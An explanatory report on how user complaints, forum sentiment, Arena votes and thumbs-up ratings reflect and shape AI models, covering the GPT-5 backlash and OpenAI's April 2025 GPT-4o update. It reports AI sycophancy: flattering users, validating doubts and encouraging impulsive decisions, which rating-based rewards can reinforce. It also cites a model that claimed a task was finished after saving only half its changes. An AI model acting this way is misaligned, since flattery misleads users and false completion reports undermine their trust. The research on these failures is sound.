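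The formula also assumes that every run is independent, which isn't true if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks. Suppose the agent always passes 24 of them, never passes 16 and passes the other 10 half the time. Its average is still 58%, but only those 10 tasks vary, so the daily margin shrinks to about 6 points. Repeating tasks makes a change on those tasks easier to detect, but it doesn't help much with estimating how well the agent codes in general, because 1,500 runs still cover only 50 problems.

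Some of the problems may be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that an automated audit flagged 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken. MarginLab selects its tasks, so it may have avoided many of these, but a task that no correct solution can pass can't show a decline.

A tracker like this would probably have missed two of the three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. The instruction to be brief lasted about four days, long enough for 200 runs. That gives a margin of error of almost 7 points, but the drop Anthropic later found was 3%. The bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only after a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, and an automated test would not normally include such a break. The lower effort setting lasted long enough for about 1,700 runs, so a drop of five points or so would probably have shown up.

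### What makes a complaint informative

A useful complaint contains details that would be unlikely if nothing had changed. One post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, says that Codex gives vague answers and takes five minutes on questions that other products answer in under 30 seconds. The writer may well be right, but the post covers three models and "the last month or so", so an engineer couldn't tell what to test. Fitch gave the release in which his problem began, a short test that reproduced it, and timings with and without the fault, and OpenAI had a fix within a day.

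Knowing when a model seemed to get worse helps identify the cause, because the possible causes work at different speeds. In Arena's votes, standards rose by 1.71 points a month, or about 0.06 a day. That is too slow to explain why a model seemed fine on Tuesday and hopeless on Wednesday. The likely causes of such a sudden drop are a change at the company, a change in how the user works, or bad luck, which should pass within a few days.

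Saved prompts and answers are better evidence than memory. Suppose a user ran the same prompt ten times in January and ten times in June, and got nine good results the first time and four the second. If nothing had changed, a fall that large would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Marking both sets together, without looking at the dates, keeps any change in her own standards from affecting the comparison. Running the prompt through the API as well can help locate the cause. In spring 2026, the API would have given normal results while Claude Code did not, pointing to the software around the model.

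In the Hacker News thread *Is it just me, or has Claude Opus gotten worse recently?*, one user describes how Claude Fable saved only half of its changes to two files, then reported that everything was done. The mistake is worrying, but it involves a different model from the one in the thread's title, and the user doesn't say whether Fable used to make it less often.

Several reports are stronger evidence than one if users noticed the problem independently. A thousand replies to a popular post may mostly come from people who started looking for faults after reading it. Reports from three strangers who each found Thai characters in an English answer in the same week are much stronger evidence, because neither rising standards nor a bad mood would produce those characters.

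Vague complaints can be right. When the routing fault began in August 2025, it affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests, and the users who got worse answers couldn't tell which server had produced them. They could report only that Claude seemed worse, and people also report that when nothing has changed.

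## How do impressions shape beliefs about AI progress?

A complaint too vague to help an engineer can still influence other people's opinions. Someone who reads thirty posts calling a new model a disappointment may believe them without trying the model, and may then decide that AI as a whole has stopped improving. Together, many personal reports create a community impression, the view of a model that people on a forum come to share.

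### Three years of Reddit posts

For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums about AI. They then used a language model to label posts that mentioned only one AI system as positive, neutral or negative towards it.

To check the model's labels, three people read 150 of the posts. They agreed with one another fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71). The model's labels scored 0.82 out of 1 against their majority view on F1, a measure that counts both missed posts and false alarms. The people called 82 of the posts neutral and the model only about 65, so Reddit posts are probably a little less opinionated than the results suggest. But the model overcounted both praise and criticism, so the balance between them was about right.

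Overall, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the positive share hardly changed. Google's trend was similar but slower. But for Anthropic's models, positive posts rose from roughly 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025, and negative posts fell from 49% to 27%. Fans gathering on Claude forums don't seem to explain this, because 37% of the posts there about Anthropic's models were negative, compared with 29% on other forums.

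OpenAI's models improved enormously in those three years, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, so a decline in quality can't explain the growing share of negative posts. Rising standards, like those of Arena's voters, may explain part of the trend. The mix of people posting probably changed too, as ChatGPT spread beyond its early enthusiasts.

### What the posts were about

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also compared posts from equal periods before and after each release, such as 46 days on either side for OpenAI. The table shows the change in percentage points for six releases.

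| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | Subjects that became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Technical problems, moderation |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 | Declining performance, inconsistent behaviour |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Missing features, outages |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Declining performance, removed features |
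| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Missing features, comparisons with other models |

DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, had the worst reception, although many posters admired its engineering. The number of posts about DeepSeek's models alone rose from 119 to 2,253, and many of the new users met error messages or couldn't connect. Claude 4 had the best reception, but Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public at the same time, so some of the praise was for that product. Around the release of Claude 4.1, Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits and had a fault that it later acknowledged. Discussion of Grok 3 often turned to the politics of Elon Musk, whose company makes it.

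Reddit sentiment therefore reflects price, access and the company's reputation as well as the quality of the answers. A model could write better letters to Maria than its predecessor and still get angrier posts because subscribers can request fewer letters.

### The launch of GPT-5

Expectations for GPT-5 had been building since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, calling it the "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that using it felt like talking to an expert in any topic, and called it the best model in the world at coding and writing, according to Tangermann in *Number Five*.

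GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models, though many users assumed it was one. Some were cheap and fast, others were slower and stronger, and software called a router chose one for each request. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes how this setup caused much of the backlash. The router broke for part of launch day, and in a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

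Even a working router could give people very different impressions of GPT-5. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model could switch during a conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). On one independent index, GPT-5 ranked first at a high reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting.

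OpenAI also removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o, whose warm and often flattering manner many people liked. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained that the change had broken their work routines. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paid users had it again by default, according to Willison. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake.

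Users described GPT-4o's successors as cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that nobody had published measurements to test such claims, and its own clinical assessment doesn't support the claim that the newer models had lost empathy. People may have been reacting to a change of style or to losing something familiar.

It is hard to tell how many users were unhappy. The day after the launch, VentureBeat cited a 172-vote poll on X in which the overwhelming response was "Kinda mid". More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back, or roughly six in every million of ChatGPT's approximately 700 million weekly users. Most unhappy customers never sign a petition, so the true number was surely higher, but neither figure gives much idea of how much higher.

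### A blind test with self-reported results

An anonymous developer's blind test let people check their own reactions to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two unlabelled answers in each, and learned at the end which model they had preferred. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. This suggests that some of the hostility to GPT-5 came from its launch rather than its answers.

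But the sample is weak because it includes only people who chose to post. Suppose visitors were evenly split, but those who turned out to prefer GPT-5 were surprised and so were one and a half times as likely to share their result. GPT-5 would then win 60% of the posted results. If GPT-4o's fans had instead posted more often to prove a point, the same even split would have looked like a win for GPT-4o. The posted results were also unverified, and each could rest on as few as five rounds.

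The test also left out much of what people were arguing about. The developer used the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, and told both models to write short, unformatted answers, because otherwise visitors could easily tell them apart. These choices removed GPT-5's main advantage and some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers missed. Visitors also judged only single answers, which couldn't show what it was like to lose a model after months of daily conversation.

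### How disappointment became evidence of a stall

Within days of GPT-5's launch, some journalists and academics were treating the reaction to it as evidence about AI in general. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), published five days after the launch, described GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress on language models had stalled. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In the University of Edinburgh's *GPT 5 has AI just plateaued*, an academic speculated that the new reasoning model might just be a way of making existing models work harder.

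In the New Yorker article, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made an argument that didn't depend on the launch going badly. He explained that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their large gains to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Companies kept making models bigger, but the gains shrank. They turned to post-training, which improves a pretrained model at particular kinds of task, and Newport expected this to produce smaller and narrower improvements. But he also supported his case with impressions, including the petition, a YouTube review and the opinion of Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

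The idea also reached Washington. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quotes Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, as saying that people there already widely assumed GPT-5 had failed. Kasten says elsewhere that many of the people who asked him about it barely used AI. It is less clear that this changed any policy. In *GPT-5*, thezvi feared that the assumption would lead to bad decisions, but noted that officials who favoured selling more AI chips abroad had held that view for months. GPT-5 may just have given them another argument.

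### What people compared GPT-5 with

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from what people compared it with. As Obsolete points out, people compared GPT-4 with much older technology, but compared GPT-5 with rival models only a few months old. OpenAI had also released much of its progress between the two in models such as o1 and o3. If it had saved all of that progress for one release, GPT-5 would have looked like a much bigger step.

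Old benchmarks also made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look small. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain was 26 points, compared with 67 for the first, but GPT-5 had only 33 points left to gain. The failure rate fell by a factor of three from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (100% to 33%) and by a factor of five from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (33% to 6.6%).

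METR's time horizon avoids this ceiling. It measures how long a programming task would take a person if the model can complete such tasks half the time. If the horizon grows by a factor of R in a given number of months, then

doubling time = months / log₂(R)

| Step | Months between releases | Change in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 6.7 months |
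| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 6.1 months |

Obsolete called the smaller second increase a relative slowdown, but GPT-5 also arrived five months sooner. The estimates are too rough for the difference between 6.7 and 6.1 months to mean much, and they certainly don't show a stall.

### What happened in the following year

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of the supposedly disappointing GPT-5, then solved 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*.

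The first and last scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI revised the set in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new version has 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones. A few changed problems can't explain a rise from 5%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but this doesn't seem to explain the rise, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and only 25% of those it had.

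Newport could reply that mathematics is the kind of specific skill that post-training improves. But programmers noticed a change too. In January 2026, Willison wrote that two recent models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now handle many harder coding problems. This is one programmer's impression, but he tests new models constantly. Newport's suggestion that AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while" turned out to be wrong for mathematics and coding within months.

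### Why many users saw little change

A request for a recipe or a short condolence letter may already get an answer that needs little improvement. thezvi argues that a model's intelligence no longer limits how well it handles many everyday requests, so further gains are rare and hard to notice. Altman said that chatbots were "not going to get much better" but that the underlying models were still improving rapidly. thezvi takes the remark about chatbots to refer to casual chat.

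Small gains in reliability are easier to notice on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose one model gets 95% of steps right and another gets 99%. A person asking single questions would see one mistake in 20 answers from the first and one in 100 from the second, and might never notice the difference. But if a programmer gives each model a 20-step job that any mistake would ruin, the first succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and the second 82% (0.99²⁰).

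Users also can't tell how good an answer is if they can't check it. Few people could tell a correct solution to a FrontierMath problem from a convincing wrong one. Other users don't have the strongest models because they use a free version or an older product that their employer has approved. Their view of AI may be accurate for the models they use but well out of date for the strongest ones.

### Does better mathematics mean better writing?

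A rise in mathematics scores doesn't show that a model writes better letters. Even skills that are easy to test don't always improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

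Writing can lag even further behind. GPT-5.2 was one of the two models whose programming so impressed Willison, but Surge AI's expert writers ranked it 30th of 35 for writing. Developers can check mathematical answers automatically millions of times during training, but they have no equally dependable way to check whether a condolence letter is tactful. People who said in 2025 that AI prose wasn't improving may therefore have been right, even if they were wrong about AI in general. Only blind comparisons of AI writing could settle whether it was improving.

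### How opinions can feed on one another

A shared opinion can drift from what people would think on their own. Salganik, Dodds and Watts demonstrated this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split these people at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

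The worlds were like eight reruns of history with the same songs and the same kind of listener. To measure how much luck mattered, the researchers took each song's share of downloads, m, and averaged the difference between every pair of worlds:

unpredictability of a song = average of |m_j − m_k| over all pairs of worlds j and k

If a song got 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 points, which average 6. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group at random and measured the differences between its halves.

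Songs' shares varied more between worlds where people could see the counts than between groups choosing independently. In all eight worlds, popular songs also became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, since the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

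False information can have a lasting effect too. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity shown for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A Reddit page resembles the second music experiment, because posts with many upvotes appear near the top and attract more readers. If the first popular post about a model is hostile, it may prompt more complaints, while a different first post might have led to a better reception for the same model. But forum users also share useful information. A post explaining how to switch to GPT-5's reasoning version would change readers' opinions by helping them get better answers, and that kind of influence makes the shared view more accurate.

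### How many people are behind an outcry

Direct evidence about AI forums is more limited. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around GPT-5's launch. The posts came from just 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for practical tasks such as work. People who used the hashtag wanted the old model back, so these figures can't show how common attachment or dependence was among all users.

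If Reddit is similar, the data from Rahimzadeh and colleagues contains fewer independent opinions than posts. They found a 10.3-point rise in negative posts after GPT-5, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points if every post is independent. If each person posted four times and always expressed the same opinion, the margin would double to about 3 points. The rise would still be clear, but many of the smaller shifts around other releases might not be.

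Neither study shows whether reading other people's posts changed anyone's mind. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report one suggestive post from the release of Claude 4.1, whose writer advised people to save screenshots immediately so they would have proof when Anthropic quietly made the model worse. Someone who expects a decline that strongly may see one in a few bad answers that came by chance. A proper test would hide vote counts and comments from a random half of a forum's readers, then compare how the two groups rated the same answers.

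### Errors in both directions

Launches tend to make a model look better than it is, because the company chooses what to show. OpenAI's 2024 demonstration of GPT-4o included live voice conversation and a camera feed, but many of the abilities it showed weren't available when people first got the model. On Reddit, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any subject Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured. Some charts in the GPT-5 presentation contained errors.

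Benchmark scores announced at a launch need the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports 62.7% with its standard set-up. Both figures may be accurate, because the software around a model can change its score a great deal, but someone who saw only the announcement would think the model had almost completely solved the test.

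Early-access reviews can be honest and still too favourable. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who tried GPT-5 before its release, gave it a good review and expected opinion to improve as people learned to use it. Willison, who also had early access, hadn't noticed any hallucinations. Both knew how to get good results from a new model, while ordinary users who tried GPT-5 on August 7, its release day, may have done so while its model router was broken.

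Striking failures have the opposite effect. Soon after GPT-5 launched, VentureBeat reported that the model couldn't solve 5.9 = x + 5.11 (the answer is 0.79). That was a real weakness, but with 700 million weekly users, even a mistake that one user in 100,000 sees in a week would give 7,000 people an embarrassing example to post.

People made both kinds of error about DeepSeek R1. thezvi argues that they overrated it in January 2025 because of a misleadingly low cost figure, an attractive app that showed the model's reasoning, and good timing. Investors sold about a trillion dollars' worth of technology stocks. Meanwhile, negative posts on Reddit rose by 16 points, largely because so many people couldn't get the app to answer.

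## What do AI companies do with votes, ratings and complaints?

If a user likes the letter a model wrote to Maria and presses the thumbs-up button under it, the developer may use that rating to train the model's next version or to decide whether a version it has already trained is ready for release. If the user votes on Arena instead, the developer may also quote the resulting score in an announcement. All of these uses reward the company for higher ratings, which a model can earn by writing better letters or by flattering the person who asked for them.

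### From a rating to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, and then trains it with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

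A small change in those weights can reverse what the model learns. Suppose the user has written her own letter to Maria and asks whether it is ready to send. An honest answer points out that the letter is mostly about the user's own losses, while a flattering one calls it beautiful. In this invented example, the honest answer scores 0.80 for quality and 0.60 for user approval, and the flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.75. If approval has weight w, then

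reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When w is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.715, but when w is 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.725 to 0.70. The two tie at w = 0.4. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation, even if nobody at the company wants that.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs it through automatic tests and safety checks. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the update to a small group of users and compares their ratings, choices between answers and product use with those of users on the old version.

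Arena's votes also influence model development, through private tests and the data Arena shares with companies. Arena tells visitors that their feedback on models with codenames can "directly influence which models move forward" (LMArena). Maureen Zhang writes in *LMArena*, a company profile for Contrary Research, that this testing helps developers choose among dozens of internal candidates. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Arena also uses the votes to train its own product, Max, to choose which model to send each prompt to.

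Companies have publicly used subjective evidence in different ways. Meta advertised Llama 4 with an Arena score, OpenAI reported that its testers preferred GPT-4.5, and Anthropic used complaints to find and fix faults in Claude.

These accounts show that votes and ratings can affect training and releases, but outsiders can rarely trace a change in a model's behaviour to particular ratings. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days.

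### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and expected this one to be fairly subtle. But the new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI, the answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

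By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

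OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports a firmer test, such as training the same update again without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. There is documentation that OpenAI trained the model on user ratings and that the model became sycophantic, but only the company's own estimate of how much of the change came from the ratings.

Before release, the automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

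### Why the testers noticed and the ratings didn't

In this case, the informal impressions were right and the aggregate ratings were misleading, partly because the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then checked, among other things, whether it earned them. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would score well on both the reward signal and the test. Testing it on ten times as many users would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem.

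The automatic tests had a different weakness in that they could catch only problems someone had written a test for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The expert testers could notice a problem without such a test, as Christoph Heilig did when he read GPT-5's stories.

The testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify the danger, which made their warning easy to overrule. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's change in tone and style.

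One correct warning also doesn't show how often such warnings are correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so only 31% of their warnings would be correct. Cancelling every update that made a tester uneasy would waste a lot of good work. But investigating each one for a few days could easily be worthwhile, because these updates are about three times as likely as the average update to have a serious flaw. OpenAI hasn't published figures like these for its own testers.

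OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process, considering an early trial for volunteers, and planning to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose between several default personalities.

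### Do people rate flattery as better?

The GPT-4o case involved several changes at once, so it can't show how much sycophancy alone raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect in two randomised experiments.

They first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models of the time. One of their sources was a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

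In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict of this kind and imagined being the person seeking advice. Half saw an AI answer that approved of what the person had done, and half saw one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did. The table shows how much sycophancy changed ratings on seven-point scales.

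| What participants rated | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people in both experiments rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.30 to 0.97 points in the first experiment and 0.27 to 0.66 in the second. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effect on quality ratings was modest, but reinforcement learning applies such a preference to a huge number of answers.

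The experiments can't show whether the higher ratings were a mistake. Someone who has just had a painful argument may reasonably value an answer that makes them feel better. But the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Users rated these answers higher on average, even though they were less helpful to anyone who wanted to understand the other side of the conflict.

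Each participant in these experiments also saw only one kind of AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people compared three unlabelled chatbots after short conversations with each about a personal situation. One agreed with the user, one presented several views without taking sides, and one questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting, so length and layout shouldn't account for much of the difference.

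When asked which of three chatbots they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even split. If the other two shared the remaining votes equally, and people would choose between any two chatbots in the same proportions, the agreeable one would beat either of the others about 71% of the time. That is a lead of about 150 points on Arena's scale.

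A real model wouldn't gain 150 points in the overall ranking by agreeing with everyone. The experiment covered only personal advice, the three chatbots had deliberately different manners, and wanting to continue a conversation isn't the same as judging an answer better. Agreement also matters little to someone who wants working code. But even a small fraction of this advantage could reorder the leading models, because their scores are close.

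People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising users' strengths. The two did not clearly differ in how well they provided practical advice and new perspectives. A single thumbs-up would combine all these qualities into one rating.

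### Would later ratings solve the problem?

OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction assumes that people eventually tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a similar idea with 1,364 people over three weeks. Some discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot.

People with the sycophantic chatbot continued to find it more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot. A company that measured only satisfaction with its chatbot would have counted the sycophantic version as a success throughout. The study lasted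 three weeks, which may be too short for people to get bored with the chatbot or discover that its advice was bad.

Asking people more directly about sycophancy might help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. It distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones very well, with ratings 2.32 standard deviations apart. In conversations about moral questions, for example, the average score for uncritical agreement was 4.36 for the more sycophantic chatbots and 2.39 for the others. So people can recognise sycophancy when asked about it, even though they may still give a sycophantic answer a thumbs-up.

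Counting complaints would be less useful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and positive feelings in about 10%. Some people worried that the chatbot validated harmful thoughts or encouraged users to cut off relationships, while others valued it for emotional support. A company that subtracted one group from the other would see almost no problem. Many users later campaigned for GPT-4o's return, though not only because it flattered them.

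### Arena becomes a business

Votes are also worth money to the organisation that collects them. When Arena's founders turned their university project into a company in 2025, they hadn't fully worked out a business model, but they knew AI companies wanted neutral evaluations (Arena). That September they launched AI Evaluations, a paid service. According to LMArena, it gives customers detailed analyses based on users' feedback, samples of the underlying data and agreed delivery dates.

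In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, announced that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so this is a little over $8 million a month. The annualised figure had more than tripled since December. But Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use rather than a fixed subscription, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

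In October 2026, investors put another $200 million into Arena at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In January, it was valued at $1.7 billion and had annualised revenue of $30 million.

Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among Arena's primary customers. The profile covers public rankings as well as confidential tests, so it doesn't show how much each company pays. Sacra infers from Arena's rapid early growth that most of the revenue came from a few AI developers and other large companies.

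### The conflict of interest

Arena gets money from companies it ranks, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch highlights in the headline of *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. A developer that dislikes its public score can spend less on private evaluations, and losing one large customer could be expensive for Arena. Credit-rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies whose bonds they rate usually pay for the ratings.

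Sacra reports that Arena's customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts in their tests. Arena therefore earns more if a developer tests thirty variants than if it tests one, which gives it a financial incentive to allow more testing even if nobody sells a higher rank. The fixed limit on private variants that Singh and colleagues had asked for would now probably reduce Arena's revenue. This incentive is not evidence of Arena's motives, and companies were already testing many variants there in early 2025, before the paid service existed.

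When it launched the paid service, LMArena responded to such concerns by promising to evaluate all models by the same method, keep the public ranking free, reserve a sizable part of its testing for public and open models, and offer flexible prices to non-profit organisations. Angelopoulos has called the public ranking a charity and said companies can't pay to have a model added or removed, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*.

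Arena also doesn't let its customers, the developers, withdraw a model that is already public once testing has started, even if they are disappointed with the results, though they can withdraw an unreleased one. It publishes the public model's score when the test is complete.

Arena has published its ranking software and a fraction of its data, and says this lets anyone audit the ranking. Outsiders can check whether the software calculates scores correctly from the published votes, but they can't check every vote behind today's scores or see the results of private tests.

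Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay neutral. Developers pay for its evaluations partly because other people trust its rankings, and they would have little reason to pay if everyone knew the ranks were for sale. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes independence from the companies it evaluates as Arena's main defence against competitors. This incentive should discourage obvious favours, but it is weaker for small decisions that few outsiders would notice, such as how often to show a new model or how many variants to allow.

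Sacra treats the conflict as a risk to Arena's reputation and reports no case in which a payment changed a score. It also warns that developers may increasingly tune unreleased models to win Arena votes. That could make the ranking less useful even if Arena treated every customer equally.

### Who should pay for public evaluation?

Arena defends taking the money by saying that free comparisons are expensive to provide, since it pays to generate both answers in every battle. According to the Latent Space interview, this was the main use of the $100 million it raised in 2025. Angelopoulos says the platform has collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and attracts more than 10 million visitors a month. A university research group would struggle to pay for a platform of this size.

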